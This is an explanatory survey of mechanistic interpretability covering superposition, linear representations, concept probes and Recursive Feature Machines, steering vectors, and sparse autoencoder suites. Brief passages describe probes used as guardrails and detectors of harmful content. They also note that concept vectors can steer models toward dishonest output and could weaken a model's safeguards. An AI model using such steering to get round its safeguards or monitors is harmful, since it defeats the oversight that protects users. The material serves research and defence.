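# Finding and Using the Internal Structures of Large Language Models at Scale

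## What internal structures are and what it takes to study them at scale

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. The scores depend on the text and on the model's weights, billions of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the scores fit the continuations in a very large body of writing. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write rules for conjugating verbs or recalling capital cities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases, engineers do not understand the mechanisms that training has produced.

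Those mechanisms nevertheless have parts that people can find and study. These parts are *emergent*, meaning that training formed them and no designer specified them. An emergent structure in this sense can form gradually, and it doesn't have to resemble anything a person would do. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition using a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

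Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such structures and try to work out what they do. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components and investigate what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a human concept and search for the components that match it. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network's decisions understood if knowing its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as finer control.

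### From text to word scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write, leaving out a normalisation step, as

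x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. The layers pass information through it, and it does no processing itself.

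Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector at each available position, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The head turns these dot products into weights that sum to one, uses them to average a value vector from each position, and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream. The queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, and a separate pair of matrices determines what information moves.

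The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. A neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the stream and applies a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with a vector stored for that token. The model then computes probabilities from these logits. Even a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but a model needs layers to use words before the current one.

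The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain just as many.

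### Features, directions and superposition

An activation, when the word refers to a layer rather than a neuron, is the whole vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents in such vectors. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three ways to define a feature. The first counts any function of the input, but this would include "cat plus car", which does not seem to be a feature in the way that "cat" and "car" do. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had discovered but nobody had yet named. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron,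 though the paper acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

The most common proposal is that a model stores a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Word vectors were an early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The dot product of an activation with a feature's vector measures how strongly the activation expresses that feature.

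Such directions do not always correspond to single neurons. The correspondence is more plausible in the MLP than in the residual stream, because the MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes those axes special. The residual stream has no such axes, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But even in the MLP, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, although later work has found neurons more readable than this suggests. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so some neurons must take part in several features at once.

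Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this can work. Place three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, the activation equals A's direction. Reading it along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. These false readings are called interference. Because both are negative, ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves the exact readout of 1 for A and 0 for the others.

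When A and B are both present, the activation is A + B, and the reading along A is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reading along B is also 0.5, so the model recovers both features at half their true strength. The reading along C is −1, which the threshold again sets to zero. When all three features are present, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are present.

The arrangement's usefulness therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present on one input in twenty, independently of the others. About 13.5% of inputs then contain exactly one feature, which the model reads without error, and only about 0.7% contain two or more. If each feature is present half the time, half of all inputs contain two or more, and the arrangement works poorly. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and their sparsity makes superposition useful.

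Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements through training alone. Their networks compressed a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions, then tried to recover the list using a ReLU at the output. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each picks up about +0.31 of the other. A threshold at zero would let this through, and the networks learned to raise the threshold slightly. A comparison network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the equilateral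 triangle above is the best layout. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", where features differ in importance and tend to occur together.

High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features than the plane because they contain enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) bound the number of dimensions needed to store *m* features when at most *k* are present at once. If the model must recover each feature to within a fixed error using a single dot product, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and the minimum is not much smaller. The upper bound holds because, if every pair of features interferes by less than the allowed error divided by *k*, the combined interference from *k* features stays within the allowed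 error. For a fixed *k*, the number of features that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling *k* roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. If the model can use any decoder instead of a dot product, the number of dimensions needed grows only about in proportion to *k*.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind all of this stands an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis, which says that an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

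activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here each *a* is a feature's direction and each *z* is that feature's strength on the given input. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two properties that the formula combines. *Composition as addition* means that the model represents two features present together as the sum of their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that when a feature is more strongly present, its vector is longer but points in the same direction.

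Both properties can fail. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives the example of a model that stores the cosine of an angle along a direction. Doubling that value produces a different angle or no valid angle, rather than a more intense version of the same one. Olah does not consider features that need several dimensions a serious threat, because most existing methods could adapt to them. A failure of addition or scaling would be much worse, and would reopen even the question of how to think about a model's weights.

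The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature in every model. Known counterexamples include the circles on which some models place the days of the week. If the claim covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features meant. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a testable claim has to name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. Their example is a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers first used linear classifiers to tell black pieces from white in its activations, and these reached only 62–75% accuracy. Classifiers that instead separated the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%, so the activations did encode the board linearly, but relative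 to the current player.

A general version of the hypothesis may also be testable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sparse sums over a fixed set of features, larger learned dictionaries should recover more of that set, starting with the most common features, and should keep what smaller dictionaries found. In their tests, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is evidence for the hypothesis, although both models they tested produce embeddings for whole texts and do not generate text.

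The vector that best detects a feature can differ from the vector the model uses to represent it, which matters to anyone who wants to change a model as well as read it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The vector (1, −0.75) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector, but it points almost 37 degrees away from the "cat" vector. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that low interference requires each detecting vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representing vectors, but does not require the representing vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

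### Why reading is not enough: ablation, patching and steering

A classifier that recovers a feature from an activation shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Information added to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a classifier at layer 40 may well detect information that no later layer uses. The classifier may also be detecting a different property that accompanies the intended one in the test data. To show that the model uses a structure, researchers have to change it and check whether the output changes as predicted.

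Researchers rely on three basic interventions. *Ablation* removes a unit or direction, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. *Patching* replaces part of an activation with a value from another run or another concept. For example, one could run a model on "The capital of France is", insert an activation from the same sentence about Italy, and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For both, Zhang and colleagues define the causal effect as the difference the intervention makes to a chosen output, such as the score of one word. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, or removes one, to change the model's behaviour. Removing a direction can therefore count as ablation or steering, depending on whether the purpose is diagnosis or control.

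If features overlap, none of these interventions affects only its target. In the triangle above, suppose only B is present and a researcher removes everything along A. The reading for B drops from 1 to 0.75. Adding A at full strength instead would lower it to 0.5. If removing a component has no effect, that component may still matter, because another may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

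### Three kinds of scale and three aims

"Scalable" has three meanings in this field, and a method can be scalable in one sense but not another. One meaning is that the method still works on large models. Elhage and colleagues developed their 2021 account of attention heads on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. A method that fully explains a small model may need too much compute to run on a large one, or may give wrong results there.

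Another difficulty is the number of structures. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Olah estimated from this that at least a hundred times as many features were still unseen. The compute needed to ablate or patch units one at a time rises in proportion to their number, so researchers often use a faster approximation to choose which units to test fully.

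The last meaning of scale is the human labour each structure requires. At one minute each, 13 million features would take one person more than 100 working years, so Anthropic tried having Claude do some of the reading. In one experiment, a Claude model rated 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each of four concepts, so that researchers could see how often the matching feature responded when its concept was present. For one of the concepts, the Golden Gate Bridge, even that many snippets contained too few examples.

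Three goals of studying internal structures are concrete enough to measure. *Transparency* is the degree to which a description of a model's internals helps someone predict what the model will do or find a fault in it. Researchers can score the predictions on new inputs, or plant a fault and compare how many investigators find it with and without the description. *Robustness* is how well a model's behaviour, or a detector that relies on its internals, holds up on inputs unlike those used to build it, measured by how much accuracy drops from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. *Steerability* is how far an intervention moves behaviour in the intended direction, weighed against the damage it does to fluency and unrelated abilities.

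## Finding the direction of a concept chosen in advance

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can find its direction with supervised learning. The researcher records the model's activations on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, then fits a direction that separates the two groups. The resulting classifier is called a probe. Companies already use probes outside the laboratory. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic runs them as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

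Early probes mostly tested whether activations contained particular facts, such as the state of an Othello board. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extended this idea under the name *representation engineering*. They looked for directions representing concepts such as honesty, morality and power-seeking, and used them both to read a model's activations and to change its behaviour. Researchers later also optimised vectors until the model produced a chosen output. *An introduction to representation engineering* distinguishes these from vectors read out from contrasting inputs.

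### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Researchers start with two sets of prompts. To find "conspiracy theorist", for example, a team from MIT and the University of California San Diego would use 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that are not, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. Ideally, the two sets differ only in the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) comes close to this by using each prompt twice, with and without a prefix that introduces the concept. Another language model can do much of the writing. For the 20 concepts on the project page *Concept definitions*, people wrote only the definitions, and GPT-5 used each one to generate five contrasting prompt pairs, 100 questions for extracting the vector,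 and 100 questions for evaluating it.

The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The last token is a common choice because attention can bring it information from the whole prompt. Each saved activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, labeled 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it does not.

The simplest way to fit a direction is to subtract one average from the other. If H₁ is the set of activations with the concept and H₀ the set without it, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines the difference of means as

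d = (1/|H₁|) Σ h − (1/|H₀|) Σ h

where the first sum runs over H₁, the second runs over H₀, and |H| is the number of activations in a set. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers. Two prompts about conspiracies give (2, 0, 2) and (6, 4, 0), and two ordinary prompts give (0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 0). Then

mean with the concept = (4, 2, 1)

mean without it = (2, 2, 0)

d = (2, 0, 1)

We can classify a prompt by its score, the dot product of its activation with d. The conspiracy prompts score 6 and 12, and the ordinary prompts score 0 and 8, so the group means are 9 and 4. A natural cut-off is halfway between the means, at 6.5. This cut-off misclassifies two of the four prompts, even though d was computed from these same prompts. The errors occur because activations within both groups also vary a lot along (1, 1, 0), and this irrelevant variation affects the scores.

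A linear probe can learn to ignore it. The most common type, logistic regression, computes the probability that the concept is present as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and researchers use it as the concept's direction. In the example, w = (1, −1, 0) with b = −1 gives w·h + b = 1 for both conspiracy prompts and −1 for both ordinary ones, so the probe classifies all four correctly. This w subtracts the second coordinate of h from the first, which cancels the variation that the groups share. More generally, if both groups have a Gaussian spread with the same covariance matrix Σ, the w that best separates them points along Σ⁻¹d instead of d.

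Two other options are linear regression, which fits w·h + b to the labels directly, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. PCA does not determine whether the concept increases or decreases along that direction, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* flips the vector if the activations' positions along it correlate negatively with their labels.

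Whichever method researchers use to find a direction, they have to test it on new text. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, consists of 4,096 numbers. With only 200 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept.

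### The Recursive Feature Machine

A difference of means and a linear probe both put a flat boundary between the classes. But a concept could depend on several directions, or show up only when an activation lies in a certain range along one of them. For such concepts, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) uses a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a non-linear predictor that learns which directions in its input matter for its predictions. A revised version appeared in *Science* in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

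The RFM predicts a new activation's label from its similarity to the training activations. It measures similarity with a kernel,

K(x, z) = exp(−(1/L) √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

which equals 1 when x and z are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. L sets how quickly it shrinks. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance, and it starts as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally. The RFM then repeats two steps.

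1. Fit a predictor f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the training activations. Solving a system of n linear equations gives the weights α. This is kernel ridge regression.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient of f, a vector that records how fast the prediction changes as each number in the activation changes. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose to get a matrix, and average these matrices:

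M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

This average, called the average gradient outer product (AGOP), becomes the new M, which the next round uses to measure distance. Two points now count as far apart mainly when they differ along directions that strongly affect the prediction.

The method averages the outer products of the gradients rather than the gradients themselves, which keeps opposite gradients from cancelling. Suppose three training points have gradients (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction is most sensitive to the first coordinate, rising along it at one point and falling at another. The average gradient is (0, 1/3), which shows no sensitivity to the first coordinate. The average of the outer products is a matrix with 8/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector, (1, 0), is the direction along which the predictions are most sensitive overall. In the next round,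 a step along the first coordinate counts for almost three times as much distance as an equal step along the second.

The RFM was not invented for language models. *CAPYBARA*, a framework for predicting antibody measurements, uses an RFM to find which virus variants best predict the antibody response to another variant. Each coordinate represents one variant, so the diagonal entries of the AGOP rank the variants directly. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning, so Beaglehole and colleagues use the AGOP's eigenvectors instead.

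They train a separate RFM on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, and take the top eigenvector, scaled to length one, as that layer's concept vector. For detection, they can keep several eigenvectors per layer. They project each layer's activation onto that layer's vectors and train a final predictor on the combined results from all layers. With one vector per layer, this reduces the data for a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B from 32 activations of 4,096 numbers each to 32 numbers.

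The method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and the prompts do not have to come in matched pairs. It also needs little computation, because the language model processes each prompt only once and its weights do not change. With 200 prompts, fitting the predictor at one layer means solving 200 equations in 200 unknowns.

### How well the vectors detect a concept

In the 2025 version of the paper, Beaglehole and colleagues tested their detectors on seven benchmarks for hallucinated, harmful, toxic and untruthful content. The table gives the percentage accuracy on three of the hallucination benchmarks for detectors that use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The task in HaluEval is to detect hallucinated answers, and the task in FAVA is to detect texts with at least one hallucination. The task in HaluEval-Wild is to sort questions that tend to provoke hallucinations into six categories.

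| Method | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM at every layer, combined by an RFM | 93.8 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Linear regression at every layer, combined by linear regression | 92.9 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Logistic regression at every layer, combined by logistic regression | 93.5 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| RFM at the best single layer | 91.6 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression at the best single layer | 92.8 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
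| LAT, from the 2023 representation engineering work | 77.3 | 54.5 | not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge the text | 60.0 | 54.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge the text | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

On HaluEval, probing a model's activations works far better than asking a model for its judgment. The Llama model reaches only 60% as a judge, while a probe on its activations reaches almost 94%. Part of this gap probably arises because the probes were trained on examples from the benchmark and could learn its labeling conventions, whereas the judges only received a prompt. One of the judges, GPT-4o, also dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

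The RFM's advantage over ordinary linear methods is much smaller. On HaluEval, the best RFM detector beats the best logistic one by 0.3 points. The FAVA and HaluEval-Wild figures have margins of error of roughly four to nine points, and HaluEval-Wild had only 50 test questions, so most of the differences between probes on those two benchmarks could be noise. FAVA is also harder than the accuracies suggest. As a judge, Llama scored 54.3% with an F1 score of zero, meaning it correctly flagged no hallucinations. A detector that flagged nothing would therefore score at least 54%, while the best probe scored 68.4%. On F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of that probe, at 0.660 to 0.652.

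The choice of method made more difference when the researchers used directions learned from question answering in HaluEval to detect hallucinations in general. At the best single layer, the RFM reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. Combining layers improved all three, and the RFM then scored only slightly higher than linear regression, with 84.6% for the best RFM combination and 84.0% for linear regression alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using every layer, which researchers can also do with linear probes.

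On the benchmarks for harmful and toxic content, detectors that used an RFM to combine layers also beat GPT-4o. On TruthGen, a truthfulness benchmark, they beat it only when they used activations from the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

### Steering with 512 concept vectors

To steer a model with these vectors, Beaglehole and colleagues add each layer's vector to the activations at that layer, at every token position:

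new activation = activation + εc

Here c is the concept vector and ε sets the strength. If c points towards the concept, a positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative ε weakens it. The researchers choose ε for each concept and model because no single value works for all of them.

The 2025 version demonstrated this on programming languages, human languages, Shakespearean English and the different senses of an ambiguous word, including some concepts that earlier contrastive methods had failed to steer. The researchers could also train on graded labels, such as the scores of product reviews, and steer towards a point on the scale. Adding the vectors for two concepts produced text that had both, for example answers that were dishonest and in verse.

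The *Science* version tested 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News lists with examples:

- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- preferences for a location, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

In one demonstration, the researchers strengthened the concept "conspiracy theorist" in a model that handles both images and text, then asked it about the origins of the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17. The model answered with the tone and outlook of a conspiracy theorist. The *Science* version also reports that concept vectors transfer across human languages, which suggests that they represent more than particular English words in the training prompts. The team acknowledges that the same vectors could also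 weaken a model's safeguards.

How a researcher extracts the vectors strongly affects how many of the 512 concepts they can steer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* finds that, on Llama-3.1-8B, earlier methods succeed with fewer than half of the concepts, and that using the model's attention to guide the extraction raises this share to about 95%. So if steering fails, the model may still represent the concept, and the researcher may have extracted a poor vector.

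This complicates one of the team's more interesting results, quoted by UC San Diego, that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use these methods on the largest systems. But larger models might score higher because they represent concepts more cleanly, or because a given extraction method suits them better, and the models the team compared differed in age as well as size. The researchers also couldn't test closed commercial models such as Claude, because the method requires access to activations. The models in the 2025 version (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B) all date from 2024.

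Larger models may also have some resistance to steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used steering to push models off their task and counted how often they recovered mid-answer while the steering was still on. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of cases and the smaller models in under 1%. This is too rare to contradict the finding on steerability.

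### What a concept vector can miss

The researcher has to name the concept before the search begins. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the MIT team, compares searching without labels to fishing with a big net, and his own method to using "bait for the right species of fish". His method takes less effort, but a search for 512 listed concepts will not reveal one that nobody thought to list. A slightly wrong definition of a concept can also mislead researchers, as it did when they first searched the Othello model for black and white pieces.

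Even with the right concept, the vector may represent another property that accompanies it. In the three-number example, suppose the third number registers exclamation marks. One of the two conspiracy prompts had some, so d = (2, 0, 1) includes a component for them. An excited but innocent prompt about football with the activation (1, 1, 5) scores 7, above the cut-off of 6.5, and is wrongly flagged. A linear probe has the same weakness when the accompanying property is consistent. If both conspiracy prompts had a 2 in third place, a probe that used only the third number would classify all four training prompts correctly, and nothing in the data would distinguish it from a probe for conspiracies. Test prompts from the same source would not expose the mistake either. Prompts that share a prefix or were generated by one model carry this risk, because the prefix or the model's style may differ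 between the groups along with the concept.

Representing a concept with a single vector also assumes that its direction is much the same in every context. *Concept definitions* measures how much the direction varies for each of its 20 concepts. A value near 1 means the direction is broadly stable across inputs, and a higher value means it changes from question to question, which makes the concept harder to steer with one vector.

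Finally, a probe may detect a property that the model never uses. Suppose the only downstream neuron that matters has the input vector (1, 1, 0). The probe's direction (1, −1, 0) classified all four prompts perfectly, but its dot product with that input vector is 0, so adding any amount of it leaves the neuron's input unchanged. Adding d, the worse detector, raises the neuron's input by 2. Researchers therefore cannot choose a steering vector by its detection accuracy alone. Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about whether the model ordinarily uses the direction, because a large enough ε can push activations to values that they would never reach on normal text.

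## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need researchers to name concepts or label examples in advance, so it can find concepts they did not think to look for. Researchers record activations from one place in a model while it processes ordinary text, often hundreds of millions of tokens, and train the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. After training, they work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

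McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two halves of an SAE, the encoder and the decoder, as

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is an activation with n numbers. The encoder turns it into a code z with M numbers, where M is much larger than n but nearly all entries of z are zero. The function σ sets negative values to zero and, in some variants, small positive values too. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by the matching entry of z and adds up the results (plus a constant) to get x̂, an approximation of x. Each column is therefore a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is its strength on that input. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the model uses.

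Training has to trade accuracy against sparsity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which in the notation above is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all the latents and is weighted by λ.

The triangle of features A, B and C from the first section shows what the penalty is for. Suppose an SAE could learn either a dictionary of the three feature directions or one of right, left, up and down. When only B is present, the activation is (−1/2, √3/2). The first dictionary reconstructs this perfectly with one latent at strength 1. The second also reconstructs it perfectly, with "left" at 0.5 and "up" at about 0.87, so their reconstruction errors are equal. The penalty is λ for the first and about 1.37λ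 for the second, so it favours the dictionary that matches the model's own features. This reasoning assumes the linear representation hypothesis.

### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty makes codes sparse, but it also makes the strengths too small. If an activation is a single dictionary direction at strength a, and the code gives it strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is given a strength of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues responded to these side effects with an SAE that computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is.

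TopK SAEs achieve much the same thing more simply. They drop the penalty, keep the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the surviving strengths down, and the researcher chooses the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But K is the same for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others.

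A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. If three latents each have a threshold of 0.2 and receive 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, they output 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The loss penalises the number of active latents, called L0, instead of their total strength. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves this number unchanged and occasionally changes it by one, so the true gradient is almost always zero and training has to use an approximation. McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at reconstructing activations for a given sparsity.

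Limiting the number of active latents per token controls only how often latents are active on average. If 50 of 65,536 latents are active on a typical token, each latent could be active on about 0.08% of tokens, or a few could be active almost all the time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs produce latents that respond to a large share of tokens and that people often can't interpret. They added a penalty that grows with the square of a latent's frequency, which largely removed these latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. McDougall and colleagues penalized frequent latents more strongly and eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

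### What a dictionary costs

For activations of width 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the encoder and decoder each need one weight for every combination of the two:

2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million weights per layer

For a model with 32 layers, that comes to about 17 billion weights. These dimensions are those of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the Qwen team at Alibaba. The model has about 9 billion weights, so one full set of dictionaries is almost twice its size. A linear probe on the same activations has 4,096 weights and a constant.

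Using the dictionaries also takes a lot of computation. The decoder only adds up the columns of the active latents, but the encoder has to compute all 65,536 dot products to find which latents are active. Over 32 layers, the encoders need about 8.6 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as running the model itself.

Training an SAE requires many activations. At two bytes per number, the activations from 500 million tokens take up about 4 terabytes for a single layer of this width. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on that many tokens in about 12 hours on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. At that rate, training one SAE for each of 32 layers would take 16 days on the same processor, and many researchers train for longer or need SAEs of several widths and sparsity levels.

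Latents can also die, which wastes some of the resources spent on training. If a latent never activates, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so it gets no training signal and stays inactive. Current training methods have largely solved this problem. *Qwen-Scope* adds a loss that trains inactive latents on the error left by the active ones, and almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents by the end of training. Korznikov and colleagues found that only 0.1% of latents were dead in their fully trained SAEs, counting a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one token in a million.

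### From a one-layer model to open suites

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. Early work on models this small found latents for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024, Anthropic had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had scaled it to GPT-4. Both models are closed, so much of the later work used SAEs trained on open models.

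Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that it knew of. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026. The table compares the SAEs in the two suites. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation.

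| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 in five sizes, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters |
| Layers | all | all |
| Places in each layer | attention output, MLP output, residual stream | residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | about 16,000 or 256,000; up to 1 million at four layers | about 32,000 to 128,000 |
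| Active latents per token | target of 10 to 150 | 50 or 100 |
| Method | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Chat models | a fine-tuned version for every size | one of the seven models |

Both suites cover every layer, so researchers can follow a concept through the whole model. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries with a million latents only for the residual stream.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary adds new features and also divides existing ones, so a single latent in a small SAE can become several narrower latents in a large one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this feature splitting in the first Gemma Scope suite, using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. The researchers trained a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If one latent stood for "starts with L", a second should add little. But the second latent raised the F1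 score sharply for L, which indicates that the dictionary had split that letter, while it made almost no difference for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

Splitting makes it unclear which level of detail is right, but each narrower latent can still be accurate. Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the token "lion" expresses both at strength 1. If the SAE has one latent for each direction, both must be active, and the penalty is 2λ. But if the lion latent points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with L" latent then doesn't activate on "lion", even though it activates on other words beginning with L.

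A researcher who uses that latent to detect words starting with L will miss every "lion". The texts that activate the latent most strongly will not reveal the problem, because the words it responds to do start with L. *A is for Absorption* found higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs, even though greater width and sparsity otherwise look like improvements.

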